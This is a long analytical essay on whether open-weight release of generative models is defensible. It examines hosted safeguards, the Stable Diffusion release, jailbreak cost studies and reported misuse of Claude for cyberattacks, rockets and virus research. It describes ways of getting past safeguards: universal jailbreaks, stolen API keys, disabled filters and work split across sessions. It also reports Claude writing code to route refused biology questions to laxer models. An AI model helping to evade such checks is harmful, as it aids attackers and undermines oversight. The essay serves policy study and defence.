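# Can the open release of powerful generative models be defended, given that it removes the safeguards companies keep in place?

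## Open release, hosted access and the argument about safeguards

A generative model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce text, images, video or code on request. Some developers keep the model on computers they control and take requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish the model as a set of files that anyone can copy, run and change. A company that runs its own service can screen requests, refuse some and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it cannot do this with copies that other people run. Critics of open release conclude that developers should not publish powerful models. Defenders dispute how much the companies' controls achieve and how much danger publication adds, and they point to what people gain from being able to use a model without going through a company.

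### Weights, open and hosted

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. There are often many billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Producing them takes a great deal of money and computing power, but anyone who has the finished weights needs only suitable hardware and some software to run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training and can change the model's behaviour a good deal.

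An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. Anyone may read, modify and redistribute open-source software under a standard licence, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, has issued one for AI that keeps to the same standard. Many models that developers advertise as open come without the training data or the full code, as Özcan and colleagues point out, so an outsider can run and alter them but cannot rebuild them from scratch or see what went into them. The missing parts matter less than the weights in a dispute about safeguards, because the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model. Much of the writing from 2022 and 2023 uses "open source" to mean open-weight release.

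Developers usually attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but this offers little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software analyst firm RedMonk, raises the more basic problem that a licence based on copyright has no force if copyright does not cover weights, a question the law has not settled.

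A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, or a partner's, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Hosting allows several kinds of safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from helping with harm. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A filter is a separate program, often a classifier, that checks requests or outputs and blocks some of them. The company can also monitor use and ban accounts. Only the effect of refusal training is part of the model's weights, so it is the only one of these safeguards that automatically comes with the weights when a developer publishes them. A developer can include a filter in the same download, but the person who runs the model decides whether to use it.

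### Degrees of access

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
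| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Staged release | Limited access or smaller versions first, more later | The pace, until the last stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | A web page or chat window | Filters, monitoring, accounts | Midjourney |
| API access | Queries from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | The same, plus limits on the rate of use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
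| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | The terms of the licence | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | The terms of the licence | BigScience's BLOOM |

A developer can also gate access by choosing who receives it. In one form of gating, called trusted access, vetted users such as security researchers can use a hosted model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Gating works fairly well for hosted models because the company can revoke access. For downloadable weights, gating depends on every recipient keeping the files private, and Solaiman notes that researchers tend to share within their circles.

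Solaiman describes a gradient of release in which each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. The developer's control does not fall evenly along this gradient, though. At every level up to and including API access, the developer can monitor use, block it and reverse its decisions about access. The argument about safeguards concerns the step from API access to downloadable release, where the developer loses all three abilities at once. Going from downloadable to fully open changes little by comparison.

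Publishing a model does not mean that everyone can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility and estimates the hardware needed to run two large open-weight models. Even in a compressed form, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $25,000 each. DeepSeek v3 needs eight of a newer chip, which together cost about $256,000, not including servers. Small models derived from DeepSeek's run on a personal computer. People without the hardware for a large model can rent it or use a copy hosted by another company, which can monitor and block its users much as OpenAI can. Many people therefore use open-weight models under some company's safeguards. But a user who wants no safeguards can run a model without them, at a cost that depends on the model's size and was close to nothing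 in the case that started the dispute.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a small number of trusted users access to DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. From May it added up to 1,000 people a week, and in July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists the safeguards. The company had removed the most explicit images from the training data. It rejected uploaded pictures that contained realistic faces, along with attempts to depict public figures, and it filtered out violent, adult and political content. Automated systems and human staff watched for misuse.

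OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images by the middle of May. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations and deactivated accounts. That comes to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images. The figure is weak evidence that the safeguards prevented much, since it covers only what OpenAI's own detection caught among users OpenAI had selected. Still, the company was able to count the violations it detected and act on them.

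Stable Diffusion arrived that August. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway led the work, and Stability AI, a London start-up run by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, supplied the computing power. The plan was a staged release, first to researchers and testers and then to the public. The weights leaked twelve days after the first hosted version appeared, according to Solaiman, and users of the message board 4chan soon made fake nude pictures of celebrities. On 22 August Stability AI announced the full public release of weights and code. The company said in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the model needed about 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought the model notable because people could run it at home on cheap hardware, although it was not the first image generator.

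The package came with a filter, the "Safety Classifier", switched on by default. Stability AI said in the announcement that users could readily adjust its settings. The model's documentation, in a copy kept by the hosting company DeepInfra, describes a checker that compares the model's outputs with a fixed set of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts. The checker therefore acted only after the model had made the picture. Stability AI could not have prevented users from adjusting or removing it, because it was one step in a program they already had. Removing it did not reduce what the model could draw.

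Stability AI ran the same model on its own website, DreamStudio, where it restricted sexual and violent prompts. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the downloadable version would have no such restrictions. Within a month the model was available in both forms, and Stability AI could enforce its rules only on the website.

In interviews, Mostaque defended the release on several independent grounds. He told Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist whose piece the Taipei Times carried, that control over such models should not belong to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". He expected 99% of users to have good intentions. He said that fake images were coming whatever his company did, and that the public would learn to discount them. When Olson remarked on the irony of the name Stability, he replied that "the instability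 and chaos was coming anyway". Elsewhere he called many AI enthusiasts' attitude paternalistic because they did not trust society, and argued that hundreds of thousands of developers with free access would build countermeasures. He told Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, that people in India, Thailand and other countries would most likely use his company's models rather than the "gated" ones of private firms.

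The most pointed attack came from Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, who wrote in September to the White House's national security adviser and its science office. In the letter, archived by Vote Smart, she contrasted the two companies, noting that people could use Stable Diffusion to make images that DALL-E 2 blocked, including violent imagery, propaganda and pornography of real people. The published code made the filter easy to bypass. Nobody could know how much illegal material users had made, because they made it on their own machines. Eshoo accused Stability AI of taking no discernible steps against misuse that it should have foreseen, and quoted Mostaque telling users who wanted to make offensive pictures to do so on their own hardware once the model was released. She asked the government to consider export controls on such releases. She did not object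 to wide access as such, and was promoting a public research cloud to broaden it.

Other critics were less sure of the remedy. Olson agreed that monopolies should not be the only gatekeepers of powerful AI, but doubted that giving a model away "democratizes" it, because democracy depends on governance and Stable Diffusion had hardly any. Gupta (2022), founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, wrote a column for the institute, *Unstable Diffusion*, in which he wanted developers to plan for monitoring after release. He also warned that filtering an API is much less useful when an open copy of the same model is circulating and its users trade tips on disabling the controls.

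The release also made it less clear who was accountable than it had been with DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI was plainly responsible. Eshoo complained about the conduct of Stability AI, which had announced the model as its own. In a later filing, Stability AI attributed version 1.0 to the research team at LMU Munich and version 1.5 to Runway, and said it had become the model's exclusive developer in late 2022.

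### The argument in four premises

Eshoo's letter contains most of an argument that people have since applied to language models, coding agents and every other kind of generative system. The full argument has four premises.

1. Companies' safeguards on hosted models prevent serious misuse.
2. Publishing the weights removes those safeguards for good.
3. Their removal adds substantial harm.
4. That harm outweighs what openness gives.

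Therefore developers should not openly release powerful models.

A defender of open release has to break the chain somewhere, and the defences differ in where they try.

Premise 1 is a factual claim about how well companies do their job. It requires only that safeguards, even imperfect ones, make people who would otherwise do serious damage fail, give up or get caught. Some defenders of open release deny this. If users can prompt their way past a hosted model's refusals, or open a new account after every ban, then publishing the model removes little protection. Olson's remark about monopolies suggests another weakness. A company steers its model toward its own interests, so what it blocks may differ from what is dangerous. DALL-E 2, for example, refused political content as well as violent content.

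Premise 2 combines two claims, that open release is permanent and that it removes safeguards. Few people dispute the first. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observe that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that malicious users have every reason to keep the old version even if the developer issues a corrected one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise notes that a host can push a fix to everybody, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it. The second claim is more open to challenge. Release certainly ends monitoring and bans, and it makes a filter shipped with the model optional, but refusal training stays in the weights until somebody removes it. Defenders who deny premise 2 put their hopes in tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives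 attempts to remove it by someone who holds the weights. Stable Diffusion's first filter had practically none. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be a harder case for the critics.

Most of the quarrel since 2022 has been about premise 3. The relevant harm is the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Mostaque denied premise 3 when he claimed that the chaos was coming anyway and when he predicted that the community would build countermeasures. Skilled people could use Photoshop to fake an embarrassing photograph of a politician long before 2022, and Olson thought Photoshop might still do it better. But Stable Diffusion was free, needed much less skill, and let a user try again until a picture looked convincing. Its marginal risk was that more people could make passable fakes, and could make more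 of them.

The baseline for this comparison shifts, depending in part on the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The first open-weight model to cross a dangerous level adds the most risk, and a fifth one of equal ability adds little. This gives developers an awkward excuse. Olson conceded that if Stability AI had not released such a model, somebody else would have. Every developer in a race can say the same of its rivals, and if they all act on it, the harm occurs even though no single release added much to it. The argument may be a sound defence of one company, but it is circular as a defence of open release in general, because the models that "would have come anyway" are themselves open releases. Four years later, the size of the marginal risk remains unclear, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI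 Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models among the field's uncertainties.

Premise 4 requires weighing the benefits of open release against its harms, and defences of this kind concede that there are harms. Mostaque makes such a defence when he complains about Palo Alto and predicts an immensely positive net benefit. The benefits to be weighed include research that needs the weights, privacy for people with sensitive data, lower prices, a check on the power of a few large firms, and freedom from over-refusal. Over-refusal, where a safeguard blocks a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, is the basis of the complaint that filtering makes models less useful.

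Defenders of open release need to answer Seger and colleagues' argument that the only benefits that should count in its favour are those that require publishing the model. Some benefits can be obtained in other ways, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. Knowing that nearly all users mean well doesn't settle much. Mostaque spoke of billions of people using the technology. If 99% of one billion users have good intentions, ten million do not, and it then matters how much damage each of those ten million can do. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Gupta pointed out that the targets of fake sexual images had almost no recourse, and other people's access to cheaper illustrations does not compensate them.

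One defence of open release is compatible with all four premises. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), Ryan Khurana, who worked for an AI start-up, answered Eshoo that any general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish people who misuse it instead of restricting it beforehand. Khurana rejects the step from the premises to the conclusion, a step that assumes developers are responsible for harm that other people choose to do. His position is most persuasive where courts can identify the wrongdoer and a penalty or payment can partly repair the damage. Eshoo's point that misuse on private computers is unknowable counts against the first condition being met, and harm on the scale of an epidemic would not meet the second.

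### Two conclusions and two meanings of "powerful"

As stated, the argument concludes that developers should not openly release any powerful model. A conditional version would allow them to publish models only up to some level of danger. The two versions require different evidence and different senses of "powerful".

For the categorical version, "powerful" has to mean general ability, which can be judged from a model's size or scores without first asking what harm it could do. Otherwise the conclusion becomes the conditional one. But general ability fits the four premises poorly, because they would have to hold for every model in the class, and the ban would cover even an excellent translator that was no help to a criminal. The definition also depends on when ability is measured. If a powerful model is one close to the best of its day, the ban on any given model lapses as the best ones improve,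 so it only delays release. If the standard is a fixed level of ability, the class grows every year as cheaper models reach it. Size gives little help, since Stable Diffusion was alarming in 2022 even though it fitted on a home computer. Among the ten text models that people downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

On the conditional version, a model is powerful if it would substantially help a malicious user cause a specified serious harm once that user had removed its refusals and fine-tuned it for the purpose. Seger and colleagues argue along these lines that some highly capable models, though not all, will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They define highly capable models as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They are most concerned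 about extreme risks of significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure as the leading cases. They also expect that a model too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish later, once society has better defences.

Stable Diffusion would probably have passed by that standard, because fake pornography ruins lives but does not disrupt a key function of society. A threshold that only extreme risks exceed therefore permits the August 2022 release that began the argument. A critic who thinks that release was wrong needs a lower threshold or a longer list of harms. The conditional conclusion thus depends on which harms are counted and where the threshold is set for each.

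Supporters of conditional openness also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues think openness has served software well and want a rigorous risk assessment before anyone decides whether to make an exception. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated, which puts the burden on the developer who wants to publish. This difference would matter little if the tests were good, but they are still poor, so it decides most cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Its contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will be adequate. Conditional openness also depends on a threshold for acceptable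 risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models exist yet, and they would need a different margin of safety from those for hosted models, because a developer can do so little once the weights are out.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. American firms, among them NVIDIA, Google, IBM and OpenAI, also publish open models, but theirs are usually smaller. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In September RedMonk placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a leading index and level with the models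 just below those two. By one count, the share of Chinese open-weight models in enterprise traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. This success revived the political dispute. In late July, less than a week after K3 came out, the US Treasury secretary and the president's science adviser raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models, amid American accusations that Chinese developers had trained their models on the output of American ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that NVIDIA's chief executive responded within days with an open letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by the end of that week, and that Anthropic declined to sign and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a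 reply.

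## The safeguards companies keep on hosted models, and how well they hold

Premise 1, that companies' safeguards prevent serious misuse of hosted models, is stronger than the evidence supports. The best safeguards make misuse slower and more expensive, especially for people without special skills, but their strength varies widely between companies, and experts with enough time have usually got past them. This evidence comes from companies' accounts of the misuse they have caught and from tests in which specialists try to defeat the safeguards.

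### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber ability. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Suppose someone asks Astra for help growing a dangerous virus.

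Companies refuse service in some countries, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. These checks stop people who make little effort to hide, but they do much less against someone who uses another person's access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one activist hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a hosted model. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners.

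The conversation also passes through a filter, which OpenAI describes in the system card, or safety report, it published with Astra. A fast classifier checks whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained for the purpose identifies what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks the high-risk kinds. A request for help with a romance scam would normally not reach this slower check, so OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards there. The filter also has no direct information about the user's purpose, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as a poisoner.

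Refusal training is the layer of safeguards inside the model. OpenAI tests it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, Astra withheld harmful help in 97.3% of high-risk biology cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, did so in 5.8%. For cyber requests, the figures were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. A fixed set mostly measures resistance to known attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often.

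While Astra writes an answer, more classifiers monitor its internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful output. If they detect one, the system pauses the output until a separate check has assessed whether the content is harmful. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six of these requests therefore still got a substantive answer, although SecureBio has noted that the answers vary considerably in risk.

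Later review can find what the filters missed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal. Accounts that cross a threshold get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. This review comes after the user has received the answer. It also depends on records, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none.

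When a reviewer confirms misuse, the company can restrict, suspend or ban the account. Anthropic also shares some findings with authorities and other firms. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total is hard to interpret because it covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and one person can open many accounts. Anthropic also analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

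Finally, the company can repair the safeguard that failed, although this does nothing about the answers people already have. OpenAI reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes its defences and tests again, and the repair reaches every user at once. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, an area where it had found serious misuse.

### The misuse Anthropic found

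Anthropic's threat report is among the most detailed public records of what these layers catch. The company released it on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so the report gives no rate of misuse or estimate of how much the company missed.

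The biological cases are the best evidence for premise 1. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. The block led Anthropic's investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help. The safeguards did not end the project, but they seem to have made Claude much less useful to it.

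Neither success was complete. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Three more biological cases met little or no obstruction from the classifiers. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins with medical uses. Anthropic had deliberately left these outside the classifier's scope because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic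 does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harms, and that vetting users is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic mostly acted after the damage was done. It found that several affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, had used Claude to break into companies. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and gained access to an airline's systems holding data on tens of millions of passengers. In one breach, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours, too fast for most reviews to keep up. A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records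 from a North African government agency. Anthropic banned the ShinyHunters accounts and informed authorities and victims, which may have prevented further attacks.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but let others through, partly because the group spread the work over many sessions and hid its purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic then banned the accounts it could link to the group, but the group had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

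Only one of the cases, which was one of distillation, involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This may be because their stricter safeguards worked, or because misuse of these models is harder to notice. One criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

No company can tell from its own records how much misuse its safeguards prevented. People who give up after a refusal leave little trace, and people who move to another provider look much the same to the company. The chikungunya platform is useful evidence because Anthropic could see where the refused questions went. Claude's safeguards were a real obstacle for that operator, who got around them by using a competitor with weaker ones.

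### How much effort the safeguards withstand

Deliberate attacks are a better test of a safeguard's strength, since the testers know what they tried. The main public tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), staff posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. They found at least one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

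The time needed to defeat the safeguards is more informative than the success rate. The institute tested safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, while the later system's took more than seven hours and required a new method. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found that simple, widely available attacks still worked on some other recent systems.

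Protection also varies by subject within a single company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, put the time needed to bypass safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes such gaps to how much work a company puts into its defences, because differences in ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance.

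Results from 2026 follow the same pattern. A New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for that model that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reported that they also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In February the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques spread, hours of expert labour will become a less reliable measure of the resources an attack requires,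 because computing time can replace some of that labour.

The seven-hour figure could understate or overstate how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI has given the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and access to its safety monitor's reasoning, and it has switched off some enforcement during tests. An outsider has none of this and risks a ban with each attempt, so the same result would probably take longer. But someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it within minutes until the company fixes the flaw. The speed of that fix therefore matters about as much as the time it took to find the jailbreak.

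FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated how much money it takes to break models' safeguards (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented attack techniques and built tools to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed with expert guidance on each of four leading models, across five areas of risk, including chemical, biological and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

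| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Random combinations alone defeated Grok 63 times and Gemini 18 times, so an attacker would not have needed much skill. FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it used only public techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the test, but the British experts still broke its safeguards. This suggests that the better safeguards stop someone who tries every public technique but do not reliably stop a specialist who invents a new one.

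Most of the protection that FAR.AI ran into with GPT-5.6 Sol probably came from the filters around the model rather than from its own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of those refusals, the model resisted fewer than 6% of the jailbreaks for high-risk biology. OpenAI's attacks were different from FAR.AI's, so the comparison is loose.

### What "accountable" means for a hosting company

The common argument against open release is that it removes the safeguards kept by accountable companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are accountable in the sense that everybody knows who runs the service and they are able to act, since they hold the records and can cut off a user. The evidence is much weaker that anyone outside a company can make it answer for a failure, which is another meaning of accountability.

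Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that the institute neither approves nor bans models and that companies take part voluntarily. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute's guidance is not binding and that Britain, unlike the European Union, has no single law on AI.

Customers can take their business elsewhere, and Raconteur advises firms in regulated industries to test models themselves rather than rely on a trusted vendor. But customers are rarely the victims of misuse. They notice a refused request immediately and may never hear about an airline attacked with the same model, so commercial pressure can push a company towards looser filters. OpenAI said that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but conceded that this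 creates friction for harmless users and promised to reduce it. Investors presumably have mixed interests too, since scandals and lost business both cost money.

Journalists depend largely on what the companies choose to publish. After Anthropic's threat report came out, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the media repeat claims nobody can verify. The complaint has some force, because Anthropic selected the cases, judged for itself how much Claude had helped and, in the biological cases, withheld the countries, the institutions and many technical details. The cyber cases are easier to check, because Anthropic published technical traces of several attackers that other security teams can compare with their own data. Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July.

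Outside testing is the best remedy so far, but it has gaps. The institute has deep access to some companies' systems, but its *Trends Report* does not name the models it compares, so a reader cannot tell which company had the ten-minute safeguard. FAR.AI names the companies, but its published result covers only one basic set of attacks. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", but for the most part they still choose which outsiders test their models.

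The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published a draft of a common scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with comments open until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points for the ability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works on, how easily people can use it and how easily they can find it. The ability unlocked counts most, and a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for it. This applies the idea of marginal risk to hosted models. The forum advises against relying on the draft for now.

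FAR.AI's results count against treating "companies" as one group in premise 1. The $58 safeguard and the $14,200 safeguard both belong to hosted models from large, identifiable firms, so being such a firm evidently does not guarantee good safeguards. One of those firms is xAI, whose Grok had already become notorious for producing sexualised images of real people.

### Imperfect safeguards and the cost of misuse

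Safeguards can be useful despite the record of jailbreaks, just as a bicycle lock that a professional can cut in two minutes still prevents many thefts. Premise 1 allows for imperfect safeguards, which can deter enough people even if experts always bypass them.

OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes many steps. A person trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, specific help with things that go wrong, and each request is another chance for a refusal or a ban. For example, if a harmful request gets through one time in six and the results are independent, a project that needs five such answers has about a 1 in 7,800 chance of getting them all at the first attempt. In practice, people rephrase and try again, and the results are not independent, because a universal jailbreak works at every step. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about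 a trick that works for a single question.

Whether the safeguards are enough to deter novices depends on the kind of harm. In biology, there are good reasons to think they help. Novices far outnumber trained virologists and need the most help from a model. The experts in the British tests were experts at breaking safeguards, which is a different skill from growing viruses. Someone who wants to use a model to make a weapon needs both skills, or must get one of them from somebody else. A capable state laboratory can assemble such a team, but it also depends less on the model's help.

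The evidence from cybersecurity supports premise 1 less well. Breaking into computers and getting round an AI company's controls take similar skills, so the people most able to misuse a model are often the most able to gain access to it. An attack can also succeed before anyone reviews the account. Anthropic itself concluded that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and several of its examples are individuals or small groups who got what they wanted from Claude despite its safeguards.

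Even good safeguards protect only while attackers have no easier model to use. If Claude refuses and Grok answers, the cost of misuse is Grok's $58, unless Claude can do something dangerous that Grok cannot. The UK institute argues that as training gets cheaper, more developers can build a model with any given ability, and some of them will guard it badly. Strong safeguards on the most capable models give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". So premise 1 is most plausible for the few best-guarded models, in the subjects their makers guard most closely, and while no comparable model is available without such protection.

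## What is lost when the weights are published

Premise 2 is that publication permanently removes the safeguards. For safeguards that depend on the company's computers, this is true as soon as someone downloads the model. For refusal training, it becomes true once someone alters the model to remove it and shares the result, which can now happen within days of a major release. The premise applies less well when people use an open-weight model through a company that could filter their requests, or when the model is too large to run at home.

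### Safeguards that depend on control of access

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | The company decides who may use the model and can cut them off | There is no account to check or close |
| Filters | Requests and answers pass through them | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring | The company can search its records for misuse | The developer has no records |
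| Refusal training | Works until a user finds a jailbreak, which the company can then repair | Works until somebody alters the weights |
| Fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only the people who install them |
| Withdrawal | The company can shut the model down or go back to an earlier version | Existing copies keep working |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute says that once a model's weights are published, the controls that depend on access are permanently lost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes filters published alongside a model as very valuable to release but trivial to disable. They are valuable because most firms that build a product on an open-weight model don't want it to give their customers bomb recipes, and a ready-made filter saves them work. But someone who runs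 the model in order to misuse it can turn the filter off.

Without monitoring, the developer also loses its best source of information about misuse. A blocked request led Anthropic to the chikungunya platform, and it would have had no such request if the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own machines. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives only anecdotes about how people use models without refusals. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The small number of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, since nobody can record most cases.

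### What it costs to remove refusals

Refusal training affects when a model uses its knowledge but leaves that knowledge largely in place. A person who can change the weights can therefore weaken the refusals cheaply, with little loss of the model's ability.

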